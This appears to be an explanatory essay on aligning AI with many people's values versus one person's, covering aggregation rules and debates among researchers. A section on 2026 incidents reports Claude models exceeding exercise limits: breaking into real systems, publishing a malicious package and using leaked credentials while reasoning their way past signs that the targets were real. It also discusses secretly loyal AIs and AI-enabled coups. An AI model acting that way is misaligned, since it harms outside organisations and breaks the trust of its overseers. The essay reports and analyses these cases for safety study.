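# Aligning AI with many people's values rather than one person's, and why the question draws so much attention

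## From one person's values to many people's

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human goals or values, but the phrase "human values" doesn't specify which humans. Researchers have traditionally cast the problem as getting one AI agent to pursue one person's goals. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this arguably insufficient, because people's goals differ and often conflict. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) gives the example of a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot cannot please all five of them all the time, however well it understands each of them.

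An *alignment target* is what an AI's makers intend to align it with, such as one person's instructions, one person's values, or some combination of many people's values. The *one-person problem* is getting an AI to reliably pursue what a single human wants or values. The *many-person problem* is deciding what an AI should pursue when the people it affects want different things. The "one person" can also be an organisation. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) counts an institution as a single human if it is united and organised enough for an AI to model it as one. A company with a settled chain of command would qualify, except during a boardroom fight.

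Economists have made a similar distinction. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate direct alignment, where an AI pursues its operator's goals regardless of the harm to others, from social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. They give an example of each failing. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data to keep the program free of racial bias. The program picks up the bias anyway, through names, addresses and schools, so it doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on a social network, and keeps using it after he finds that it is driving them into hostile political camps. Better engineering might fix Ted's program, but it wouldn't help the people on Mark's network, because Mark's system already does what he wants.

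### What a target for one person can look like

The simplest target for alignment is a person's instructions. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes this as the main target of current AI in practice, though developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Instructions taken literally can go wrong, as they did for King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Most researchers therefore want an AI to act on something beyond the literal words, but they disagree about what. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.

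Preferences have had the most mathematical attention because a *utility function* can represent them, by giving each outcome a number for how much a person prefers it. An AI that had someone's utility function could work out the likely results of each available action and take the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this approach dominates the field and leaves out too much even for one person. People build their preferences out of reasons and values, they change their minds, and they sometimes cannot say how two things they value compare.

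Nobody can write down a utility function for something like a good conversation, so developers estimate one. A *reward model* is a learned scoring function that predicts which answers people prefer. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe, developers collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well (the technique in Lambert's title, RLHF for short). The people giving feedback need not put a number on anything. They look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into the probability of such a choice:

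probability that a person picks answer A over answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

If the scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises that to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. Those choices could all come from one person, but in practice they come from many, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree. A reward model has therefore usually combined people's preferences before anyone has asked how it should.

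The most ambitious of these targets is *extrapolated volition*: what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The idea comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* illustrates it with a friend who asks for orange juice. The refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring that, because your friend would have asked for it if they had known. Another example on the same page is less cosy. Someone is convinced that they want green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of their heart, and would change their mind if they could see how much of the wish was bitterness towards people who wear them. (Yudkowsky's version for many people, coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, has the AI act on what their extrapolated volitions would agree on.)

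These targets can require different actions even when one person makes one request. Suppose a man who is trying to quit smoking tells his AI assistant to order cigarettes. Following the instruction means ordering them. A utility function estimated from his past purchases also favours ordering them. His extrapolated volition may well be for the assistant to refuse. The further a target is from what he said, the more the assistant has to guess, and the harder it is for him to check the guess.

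### Which target, and how to make an AI pursue it

In 2020, Gabriel divided alignment into a technical question, how to make an AI pursue a given target, and a normative one, which target to give it. Many later writers have kept this division. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, add that the right answer to the normative question may depend on how far an AI's influence reaches. If a personal assistant can significantly affect only its owner, aligning it to the owner's preferences may be fine. A system that could shape the whole future of humanity should not, in their view, answer to the whims of any one person.

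One can pose the technical question with almost no mention of the normative one. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent AI agents, have not lost control of them, and can safely access their main benefits. This requires only that some humans could use those benefits well, not that they do. Carlsmith accepts that people could have access in this sense even if a totalitarian regime put the AI to bad uses.

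The many-person problem is mostly normative. Even if engineers could make an AI pursue any target they could specify, the household robot's makers would still have to decide what it should do when the teenager wants music and the grandparent wants quiet. Some technical work would also remain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that computing the best action for a whole population's combined preferences is intractable, and that people who know how the AI will combine their preferences may have an incentive to misstate them. But those difficulties arise only after someone has decided to combine preferences.

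Many people object to separating the two questions. One objection is that they depend on each other, so nobody can solve the technical one first and load in whatever values they like afterwards. Gabriel made this argument, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) supports it by noting that an existing method, training on human feedback, treats deep moral commitments and superficial tastes alike. A team that chose this method would already have ruled out targets that depend on the difference. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, shows how the two questions are connected in practice. Juggins divides a target into a high-level idea, a detailed specification and an encoding that a training process can use. For an early assistant trained with human feedback, Anthropic had the idea ("helpful and harmless") and the encoding (mainly crowd workers' ratings of answers)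 but no written specification, so the raters' choices largely determined what "harmless" meant. The company later wrote a list of principles for its Claude models, drawing some from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Apple's terms of service.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) raises a different objection, that calling a question normative does not tell anyone how to answer it. LaCroix prefers to sort alignment failures by their source: the objective developers gave the system, the information people have about what it is doing, or the choice of *principals*, the people whose interests it serves. This is a useful correction, but it does not solve the many-person problem. On LaCroix's own account, a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet still be misaligned because it serves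 one group at the expense of another.

So the split is a rough one. It is still worth keeping, because a technical-sounding definition can settle the normative question without anyone noticing. 

*(Correction: the broken marker just above is a drafting slip of mine and should be deleted. The paragraph continues here.)*

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects examples of how alignment is defined. One definition refers to the goals and values that an AI's designers envisage, and another to the social norms of its user community. These definitions can conflict because a designer and a user community can want opposite things.

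### Measuring how much someone wants something

Any method of combining people's preferences needs a record of them, and some records contain more information than others. An *ordinal* preference is only a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 900, 2 and 1, because only the order matters.

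A *cardinal* preference also records how large the steps are. The standard way to find out is to offer gambles. Give the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she does not mind which she gets. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok must be 3/4 as well. (This assumes that she judges gambles by their expected utility, which real people often do not.)

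The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4, and describes the same traveller. In general, if u is a correct utility function for someone, so is a × u + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Changing the scale does not change the ratio between steps, so on either scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

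The choice of scale matters little for an AI serving one person, because every permissible scale recommends the same action, but it matters a great deal for an AI serving two. Two travellers could give identical answers to every question about cities and lotteries, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other sees it as the least bad option. Their choices alone cannot show which of them would gain more from going. Deciding that requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss, which has to rest on some further assumption.

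### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose an AI serves three people and can act in one of three ways, P, Q or R. Their utilities are:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 8 | 30 |

Ana and Ben like P best and find Q a decent second. Ana would accept Q in place of a gamble with a 60% chance of P and a 40% chance of R. Chloe likes R best, and for her Q is only about a quarter of the way up from P to R. Dividing all of Chloe's numbers by three would describe the same preferences, so her 30 shows that she cares more than Ana only if someone has already established that their units match.

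An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or values into one ranking, choice or policy. Three familiar rules give different answers here. Majority voting picks P, adding up the utilities picks R, and multiplying them picks Q. Each rule has serious defenders, and even a perfectly obedient AI would need someone to choose among them.

The first of two disputes is over how to make that choice. Some theorists want to combine people's values by adding them up, voting or bargaining. Some want to ask what people would agree on if they were better informed, and others would stop trying to merge values and look for rules that people with different values could all accept. The second dispute is over when to take up the question. Many researchers would wait until someone has solved the problem of aligning AI with one person, because they think an AI that nobody can steer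 won't serve anyone's values. Cederborg and Chi, in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, reply that the study of alignment targets is already extremely neglected and that delaying it is dangerous.

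## The case for solving the one-person problem first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bluntest argument for waiting. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, will kill everyone. *Aligned to whom?*, an entry in the book's online resources, calls the question in its title moot. It argues that nobody can put any particular goal into an AI, so for now it makes no difference whether people agree on which goal would be best. It adds that humanity would "love to have" the problem of choosing one.

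The same entry gives a strategic reason for keeping quiet about the choice. Asking who will get to aim a superintelligence makes it look like a prize, which governments may then race to win. World leaders should therefore first ask whether to rush ahead at all, and only later what a safe superintelligence should do.

Other arguments for working in this order don't depend on such a grim forecast. One is that the main obstacles are the same whichever human an AI serves. Another is that solving the problem for one person would solve most of it for many. A more modest hope is that an AI aligned with one decent person would be good enough to keep everyone alive while people worked out the rest.

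### Nobody can yet choose a superintelligence's goals

Suppose the AI serving Ana, Ben and Chloe had a fourth option that would kill all three of them. Each would rank it last, so any sensible aggregation rule would reject it. But the choice of rule matters only if the AI acts on the result. If it will take the fourth option whatever they tell it, they have no reason to argue about P and R.

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* explains why an AI might ignore the values people choose for it. Soares thinks working out how to aim an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all is harder than working out where to aim it. The main analogy is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough while those ancestors were simple. Humans then became clever enough to understand genes, but they did not adopt spreading them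 as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

Soares expects training to go the same way. Many different tasks teach an AI to think accurately, because accurate thinking is useful whatever its goals are. No similar pressure pushes those goals towards the ones its makers intended. Once such a system is able to reshape the world, it will probably keep its skills but not its good behaviour.

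Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* adds that nobody will get a second attempt. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first failure with a dangerous enough AI would kill everyone who could learn from it. Yudkowsky therefore sets a very low standard for success. He would accept a powerful, useful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." This standard doesn't require the AI to resolve moral dilemmas.

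Yudkowsky has long been impatient with the many-person question. When he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, he barred members of one mailing list from arguing about what it would produce unless they donated to the Singularity Institute, which worked on AI risk. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 allowed it until the Singularity.

Soares would give humanity's first AGI a simple, limited goal that ends the immediate danger, rather than ask it to work out what people value. It would then hand the future over to some process that can work out the rest. The many-person problem would still need an answer, but there would be no deadline for it.

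### How well developers could set a model's goals in 2026

Taken literally, the claim that humanity cannot get any particular goal into an AI is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience, since someone who asks a current model to translate a letter usually gets a translation. The argument depends more on whether good behaviour lasts in circumstances the developers did not foresee.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to hack into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In the worst case Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software,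 and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic diagnosed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training, and its pre-release tests had given no indication of anything so severe.

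A similar incident happened without a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on for its tests of Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the exercise allowed and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These were failures at the one-person problem, with a company in place of the person. Neither Anthropic nor the security company wanted the database broken into, so the failures didn't come from disagreement about values, and no rule for aggregating values would have helped. Someone who wants to solve the one-person problem first would expect failures like these.

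It is less clear that the models had the wrong goals. Anthropic's first report, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but the company revised that judgement in September. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a critic's list of complaints against the company, including one about a letter that told Congress the incidents were not evidence of "misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked that letter back, but its September assessment still found no sign that the models had any goal beyond finishing the exercise or had tried to hide what they had done.

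The assessment also has more encouraging findings. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but it attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further incident as bad as the four. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Developers can evidently push a model's conduct in a direction they choose, but they are much worse at judging how far it has moved.

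Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, points out that the company still raised its rating for the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic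 had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, more capable successors may not be safe.

Good behaviour in today's models wouldn't reassure Soares much. Soares imagines a team whose AIs follow instructions in English, let their operators switch them off and answer moral questions well, until their abilities suddenly increase and the training stops working. The theory is hard to test because it is consistent with almost any amount of good behaviour before that point, which is a reason to be careful with it. Soares concedes that people who doubt the theory now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, and calls that inconvenient.

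Some researchers find the good news more reassuring. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope expects AI systems to resemble human minds because they learn from what humans write. He also thinks that giving an AI a narrow goal isn't very hard in principle. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports a smaller shift. Its author used to put the chance of serious trouble from models trained purely to predict text at 5–10% and now puts it at 1–5%, because such training has kept producing predictors rather than agents with their own aims. But the author never expected most of the danger to come from such models.

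The premise holds only in a weaker form. Developers can roughly choose how a model behaves in situations they have thought of, but they cannot guarantee how it will behave elsewhere. For a superintelligence, the lack of a guarantee may be enough to make the choice of whose values to aim for irrelevant. That choice still matters for the assistants people use now, because developers already have some control over how those assistants behave.

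### The same obstacles for every human

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why alignment researchers aim at human values and leave out those of other animals. Several people replied that the hard part was aligning an AI with anyone's values, so it hardly mattered whose one started with.

A single user, Ana, illustrates their reasoning. Her values are too complicated for anyone to write down. If she rewards her AI for good work, it may find a way to collect the reward without doing the work. (Researchers call the extreme form of this *wireheading*, after experiments in which animals stimulated the reward centres of their own brains.) An AI that serves her for decades will also have to revise its aims as it learns and as she changes, and nobody knows how to specify which revisions are legitimate. None of this gets easier if the user is Ben instead.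 *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* reflects this in its first attempt to define the technical problem as getting the preferences of "an arbitrary human principal" into a machine smarter than that human.

One commenter, disagreeing with Miller, split the problem of aligning an AI with a group into two parts. The first is aligning it with one person, and the second is whatever work remains after that. The commenter thought the first part was much harder. Miller agreed that the whole problem was harder than either part, but suspected that the second part was harder than the first, and doubted that success with individuals would help much with complicated groups. Elsewhere in the exchange, Miller guessed that aligning AI with one human would solve less than 20% of the problem of aligning it with all humans.

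Neither side gave much support for its estimate of C. One participant thought that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, about adding up utilities, more or less solved the problem. Miller cited game theory to claim that no single agent can enact the collective interests of a group whose members' interests conflict, except in special cases such as agreeing which side of the road to drive on. That claim is too strong. An AI can choose a compromise such as option Q, which gives Ana, Ben and Chloe each something despite their conflicting interests, although it can't give all three their favourite.

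Miller also underestimated the one-person problem by saying that recommendation engines already learn individual preferences pretty well. They learn what people click on, which was roughly the trouble with Mark's social network.

One commenter acknowledged another reason for the field's attachment to A. Researchers sincerely believe that A is the hard part, but this belief also keeps them out of politics and out of quarrels over whose values to use. The belief may still be true, but the number of researchers who hold it is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to gain from agreeing.

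The exchange was mostly about how large the remaining problem is, which doesn't settle when to start on it. Even if the one-person problem were only a fifth of the work, the rest would be no use without a solution to it, because an AI that games its reward will do so as readily when the reward represents a thousand people as when it represents one. That is a good reason not to *deploy* a powerful AI on behalf of a group before solving the one-person problem, but it is a poor reason to put off studying aggregation rules.

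### One person as a crowd

Another, more ambitious reply to Miller was that a single person's wants already conflict and are barely coherent, so an AI fully aligned with that person would have to find outcomes acceptable to all of their incompatible parts. On this view, aligning AI with many people is a bigger task of the same kind.

When a smoker who is trying to quit orders cigarettes, his AI assistant has to weigh his craving against his resolution, which is a little like settling a dispute between two people. Some people are more divided than he is. Inner conflict can also have social causes, as when someone hides a trait that others punish but still wants to express it when those people aren't looking. Some of what an AI learns from such cases should carry over to groups.

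But groups have problems that a single person largely avoids. People can change the result by lying about what they want. Adding up the utilities given earlier favors R, which totals 30 against 20 each for P and Q. If Ana claims that P is worth 25 to her instead of 10, its total rises to 35 and she gets her first choice. Chloe can exaggerate in return, and soon the reported utilities no longer reflect what people want. The smoker's craving may cloud his judgement, but it can't lie strategically to change the assistant's choice.

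Some people also want others to suffer. Miller thought that a great many humans, perhaps most, would gladly use AI to harm certain other people, up to and including genocide. Miller gave no evidence for "most", but a far smaller share would be enough to cause trouble. An AI that served such a person faithfully would help them harm everyone they hated. One person's desires can conflict too, but a smoker who quits gets healthier lungs, whereas when Chloe gives up R, the benefit goes to Ana and Ben.

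A single person can also speak for himself. If the assistant can't tell what the smoker wants, it can ask him, and his answer is authoritative even if he later regrets it. Nobody has the same authority to answer for Ana, Ben and Chloe as a group. Families and companies do create such authorities, but humanity as a whole has none. Miller saw no more reason for people to accept an official combination of their preferences than to dissolve their countries and give the United Nations unlimited power.

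Even a perfect method for reconciling one person's wants would not reconcile the values of many people, so the two problems differ in kind as well as degree.

The argument also depends on a demanding version of the one-person problem, as the commenter who made it recognised. In a weaker version, the AI only has to follow a person's commands roughly as intended and not kill them. The smoker then settles his own inner conflicts, so his assistant learns nothing about settling anyone else's. Current developers aim mainly at something close to this weaker version, and succeeding at it wouldn't give them a method for resolving conflicts.

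### One decent person may be enough

An obedient AI might be good enough at first. If it reliably served one decent person, it wouldn't exterminate humanity, because that person wouldn't want it to. A participant in the forum exchange imagined an AGI that does exactly what Facebook engineer number 13,882 wants. The world would then "only" need that engineer to want good things for everybody (the scare quotes are the participant's). Another participant would have accepted an AI that merely followed some people's wishes without driving humanity extinct, despite thinking this outcome dramatically worse than what humanity could hope for.

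Such an AI could also help with the many-person problem. One suggestion in the exchange was to align many AIs, each with a different randomly chosen person, and have them debate. The people could then check whether their AIs had represented them fairly. If that worked, going from one person to many would be mostly a matter of organisation, though the debaters would still need a rule for ending the debate.

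This argument assumes that the one person is decent, but a technique for aligning an AI with one person's wishes works just as well for someone who wants to censor everyone else or wants humanity to go extinct. In a discussion on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a commenter guesses that about 1% of people would turn on others as soon as circumstances changed, and considers even that share damaging. The AI's user won't be picked at random, but will probably be chosen by whoever builds it, which has its own dangers.

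Even a decent person's values might not be enough if the AI is very powerful. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, so an AI whose goals leave out one thing humans care about could produce a future with almost nothing of worth in it. Carlsmith has asked what this implies about other humans, since two decent people may still differ after long reflection. If small errors in values are catastrophic when a superintelligence pursues them to the limit, small differences between people might be too. Anyone who thinks nearly right values lead to disaster should therefore be uneasy about letting one person's values determine the future, even if that person is decent.

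Soares's plan avoids much of this difficulty, because the AI would only have to end the danger and then stop, not reshape the world to fit anyone's values. One person's instructions could well be enough for that, provided the person wants humanity to survive and is willing to give up the power afterwards. Deciding who should receive that power would then raise the many-person problem again.

In more recent comments, Miller comes closer to the other side on urgency, calling avoiding extinction the urgent priority and writing that "all else can wait". But Miller sees no serious reason to think anyone can keep a superintelligence aligned over the long term. *Aligned to whom?* likewise puts an international ban ahead of any work on what a superintelligence should want. Both would stop development before developers had solved even the one-person problem.

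## The case against leaving the question for later

People who want to start work now on the many-person problem mostly accept that an AI nobody can steer is no use to anyone. But they worry that someone will learn to steer a powerful AI before anyone has settled whose wishes it should follow.

When Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, one of his stated aims was already to give people no motive to fight over the design. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a superintelligence and humble enough to fear getting it wrong, and who asked what advice they would give an atheist American Jew with the same job. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. He might accept advice to consult everyone's considered wishes instead of his own, so the programmers ought to follow that advice themselves. Yudkowsky said he did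 not know whether several such careful teams would still find something to fight over. Otherwise he treated politics as a distraction, because he thought well-meaning researchers who failed at the technical problem would do as much damage as terrorists, and would probably do it first.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought this naive. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the proposal from the Singularity Institute (SIAI), where Yudkowsky worked, "discounts pre-singularity politics". He argued that ignoring politics made sense only if the institute built the first true AI, and it was competing with Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it won, Hibbard expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited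 George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who, by Hibbard's account, received that kind of threat after applying in 1977 for a patent on an encryption device. Hibbard also pointed out that if the AI found that humanity's wishes didn't converge and therefore stood down, nothing would stop another group from building a different one.

The Davida case is weaker than it looks because, according to Hibbard, the government later more or less gave up suppressing work on cryptography. Large companies, including Google, did come to lead AI development, but governments have not taken them over. The complaint does not depend on that prediction, because a fair design has no effect unless the people who control the project choose to use it.

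### Whoever builds it chooses by default

Suppose Ana's company builds the AI that was meant to serve her, Ben and Chloe, and trains it to follow Ana's instructions. It does P, the option she likes best. Ben happens to agree with her, and Chloe gets nothing. Nobody chose an aggregation rule, but the result is the same as under a rule that counts only Ana.

The alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, expects developers to aim their first AGIs at following instructions, partly because they then don't have to specify human values precisely. Another reason, Herd writes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, is that people who run AGI projects like power and, by definition, like their own values somewhat better than the combined values of all humanity. If following instructions is also easier, it gives them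 an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

*AI-enabled coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI, even in established democracies. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an illegal order, but a workforce of AIs could be loyal to a single leader. That loyalty might be secret and hard to detect, and a few people could keep the most dangerous AI abilities to themselves.

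Obedient AI might also make the problem of aligning AI with many people's values harder to solve later. Before anyone has such a system, its future owners can promise to share it without giving up anything they already have. Once they have it, sharing it would mean giving up real power, and they could use the AI to keep that power.

Building AI that follows instructions doesn't settle how to combine many people's values, because someone still has to decide who gives the instructions. The usual argument for waiting is that mistakes with such an AI remain correctable. Ana can cancel a bad order, whereas an AI built to pursue a fixed set of values may not let anyone revise them. A commenter on Herd's post points out that nobody at the start of the industrial revolution foresaw climate change, and expects a superintelligence to have side effects that are just as hard to foresee. The commenter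 would rather have something like a UN commission instruct the AI. That might well be safer than leaving it to Ana, but the commission would need a rule for deciding what to ask for when its members disagreed.

The default-choice argument is convincing about who will have control, but less so as a reason to study aggregation rules, because an owner who enjoys power won't give it up after learning of a fairer formula. The argument more directly supports laws and agreements that limit what owners can do, made while other people are still strong enough to enforce them.

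### Flaws that nobody finds in time

Thomas Cederborg worries about the opposite case, in which somebody sincerely tries to serve everyone but gets the design wrong. To guard against this, he proposes *alignment target analysis*, which means assuming that engineers succeed in building an AI that pursues a proposed target, then working out what would happen. He is mainly concerned with a *sovereign AI*, which acts on its own goal instead of waiting for orders.

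Cederborg's best evidence against leaving the question for later is a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in which delegates for each person negotiate in a parliament. He recounts in *A short summary of what I have been posting about* that its rules gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and that nobody noticed for more than a decade. He thinks successfully launching an AI built on this version would have been far worse than extinction.

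Even without such a bizarre flaw, an AI that does what a group wants can leave some members worse off than they would be with no AI. Suppose that with no AI, Ana, Ben and Chloe would each have a utility of 5, on the same scales as before. Majority voting picks P, which raises Ana and Ben to 10 but drops Chloe to 0. Maximizing total utility picks R, which raises Chloe to 30 but drops Ana and Ben to 0. Only Q, at 6, 6 and 8, leaves everyone better off than with no AI. We can see this without comparing one person's utility with another's, because we only compare each person's result with their own starting 5.

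Cederborg argues that the problem is general, because a group is a different kind of thing from its members. He gives the analogy of a man called Gregg, who wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living body behind. An AI that does what Gregg wants would destroy all his cells, and nobody would call this a malfunction. In the same way, an AI could do exactly what "humanity" wants, under some definition of that phrase, and be terrible for individual humans.

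The analogy goes too far. Gregg's cells have no say in what Gregg wants, while the usual aggregation rules take individuals' preferences as input. A designer could also add a guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than without the AI. But someone has to see the need for that guarantee and check that it works, and experience with ordinary politics may not help them. If 51% of voters mildly preferred that the other 49% suffer, a government that tried to oblige them would face resistance and expense, but a powerful enough AI would not.

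#### Whether there will be time to check

Many plans, like Soares's, begin with a limited AI that buys time, typically by stopping everyone else's projects. Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects* argues that the people in charge might hurry anyway. In one of his examples, the limited AI answers to the public and will permit a sovereign AI only if two-thirds of voters approve. If 70% favour a particular target and their share is falling by one percentage point a year, in four years they will be down to 66% and unable to launch anything. They may decide that a target nobody has checked properly is a smaller risk than losing the decision to people with different values.

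In his main scenario, a team of people who have enhanced their own intelligence use a limited AI to upload themselves, which gives them unlimited time to think. The newest generation then realises that the latest enhancement has changed its values. The others could find out at any moment and vote to disenfranchise it, so it has a reason to persuade them to launch at once. The team's intelligence would not necessarily save them, because putting a man on the moon takes a different skill from predicting what the moon programme will do to society, and they may have selected only for the technical skill.

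Cederborg concedes that each added detail makes this story less likely. He offers it as a counterexample to the belief that waiting is safe, and it works as one, but it doesn't show that a rush is probable. Governments and armies may be very reluctant to give a machine power they can't take back, however much they like its goals.

Safeguards might also catch a bad target late in the process. One proposal is a "last judge" who can switch the AI off if the outcome looks bad. Cederborg answers that the judge could fail, and that the proposal gives little help in choosing a target because a designer can attach such a switch to almost any AI. Another proposed safeguard is *corrigibility*, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Cederborg worries that a method might work on the limited AI and fail on the sovereign one, after its early success had persuaded people that a doubtful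 target was a manageable risk.

Today's designs may be worth studying despite the simpler objection that nobody will ever build them, because a group in a hurry will use whatever design is available. Yudkowsky regarded CEV as obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, so spending years perfecting it would seem odd. Yet people were still discussing it two decades later, and the parliamentary version became prominent with its flaw intact. Cederborg also doesn't claim to be able to find a good target. He wants to rule out bad ones and identify features that any acceptable target would need, and those results could outlast the designs that prompted them.

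The last argument for waiting is that obedient AI will do the analysis when the time comes. Cederborg replies that an AI can't help "us" get what "we" want without some rule for handling disagreements among us, including disagreements about which rule to use. If people supply the rule, they have already made much of the choice, and if they don't, the AI has to pick one. He is right that people can't delegate the whole decision, but he seems too pessimistic about delegating the rest. Given a precisely stated rule, looking for cases where it treats someone horribly is largely a mathematical search. AI could do much of that search, though people would still have to judge whether the rule was acceptable.

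### Racing for control

Opponents of waiting doubt that discussing who chooses a superintelligence's goals will start a race, because governments and companies can already see what they would gain by controlling one. Those who expect to be left out have the most reason to race, or to sabotage whoever is ahead, so they may refuse to cooperate until they have a credible answer about what they will get.

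A rough calculation shows how much a country must trust its rival before it agrees not to race for superintelligence. Suppose the country values controlling superintelligence at 1, and being shut out or dead at 0. If it races, it expects a 20% chance that the haste kills everyone and otherwise an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Its rival promises it a share of the benefits, worth 0.8, if it stays out. Assume for simplicity that nobody dies if there is no race. A promise with a 50% chance of being kept is then also worth 0.4, so the country should accept only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to keep its promise.

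If the chance of death in a race rises to 90%, racing is worth only 0.05, and a promise with a 7% chance of being kept is worth more. If every government believed that racing was close to suicide, there would be little need to discuss how to share the benefits. If governments think the danger is real but moderate, warnings won't be enough, and they will also have to believe the promise.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress starts to accelerate rapidly. Believable promises take time to arrange, and countries bargain more generously while none of them knows who will win.

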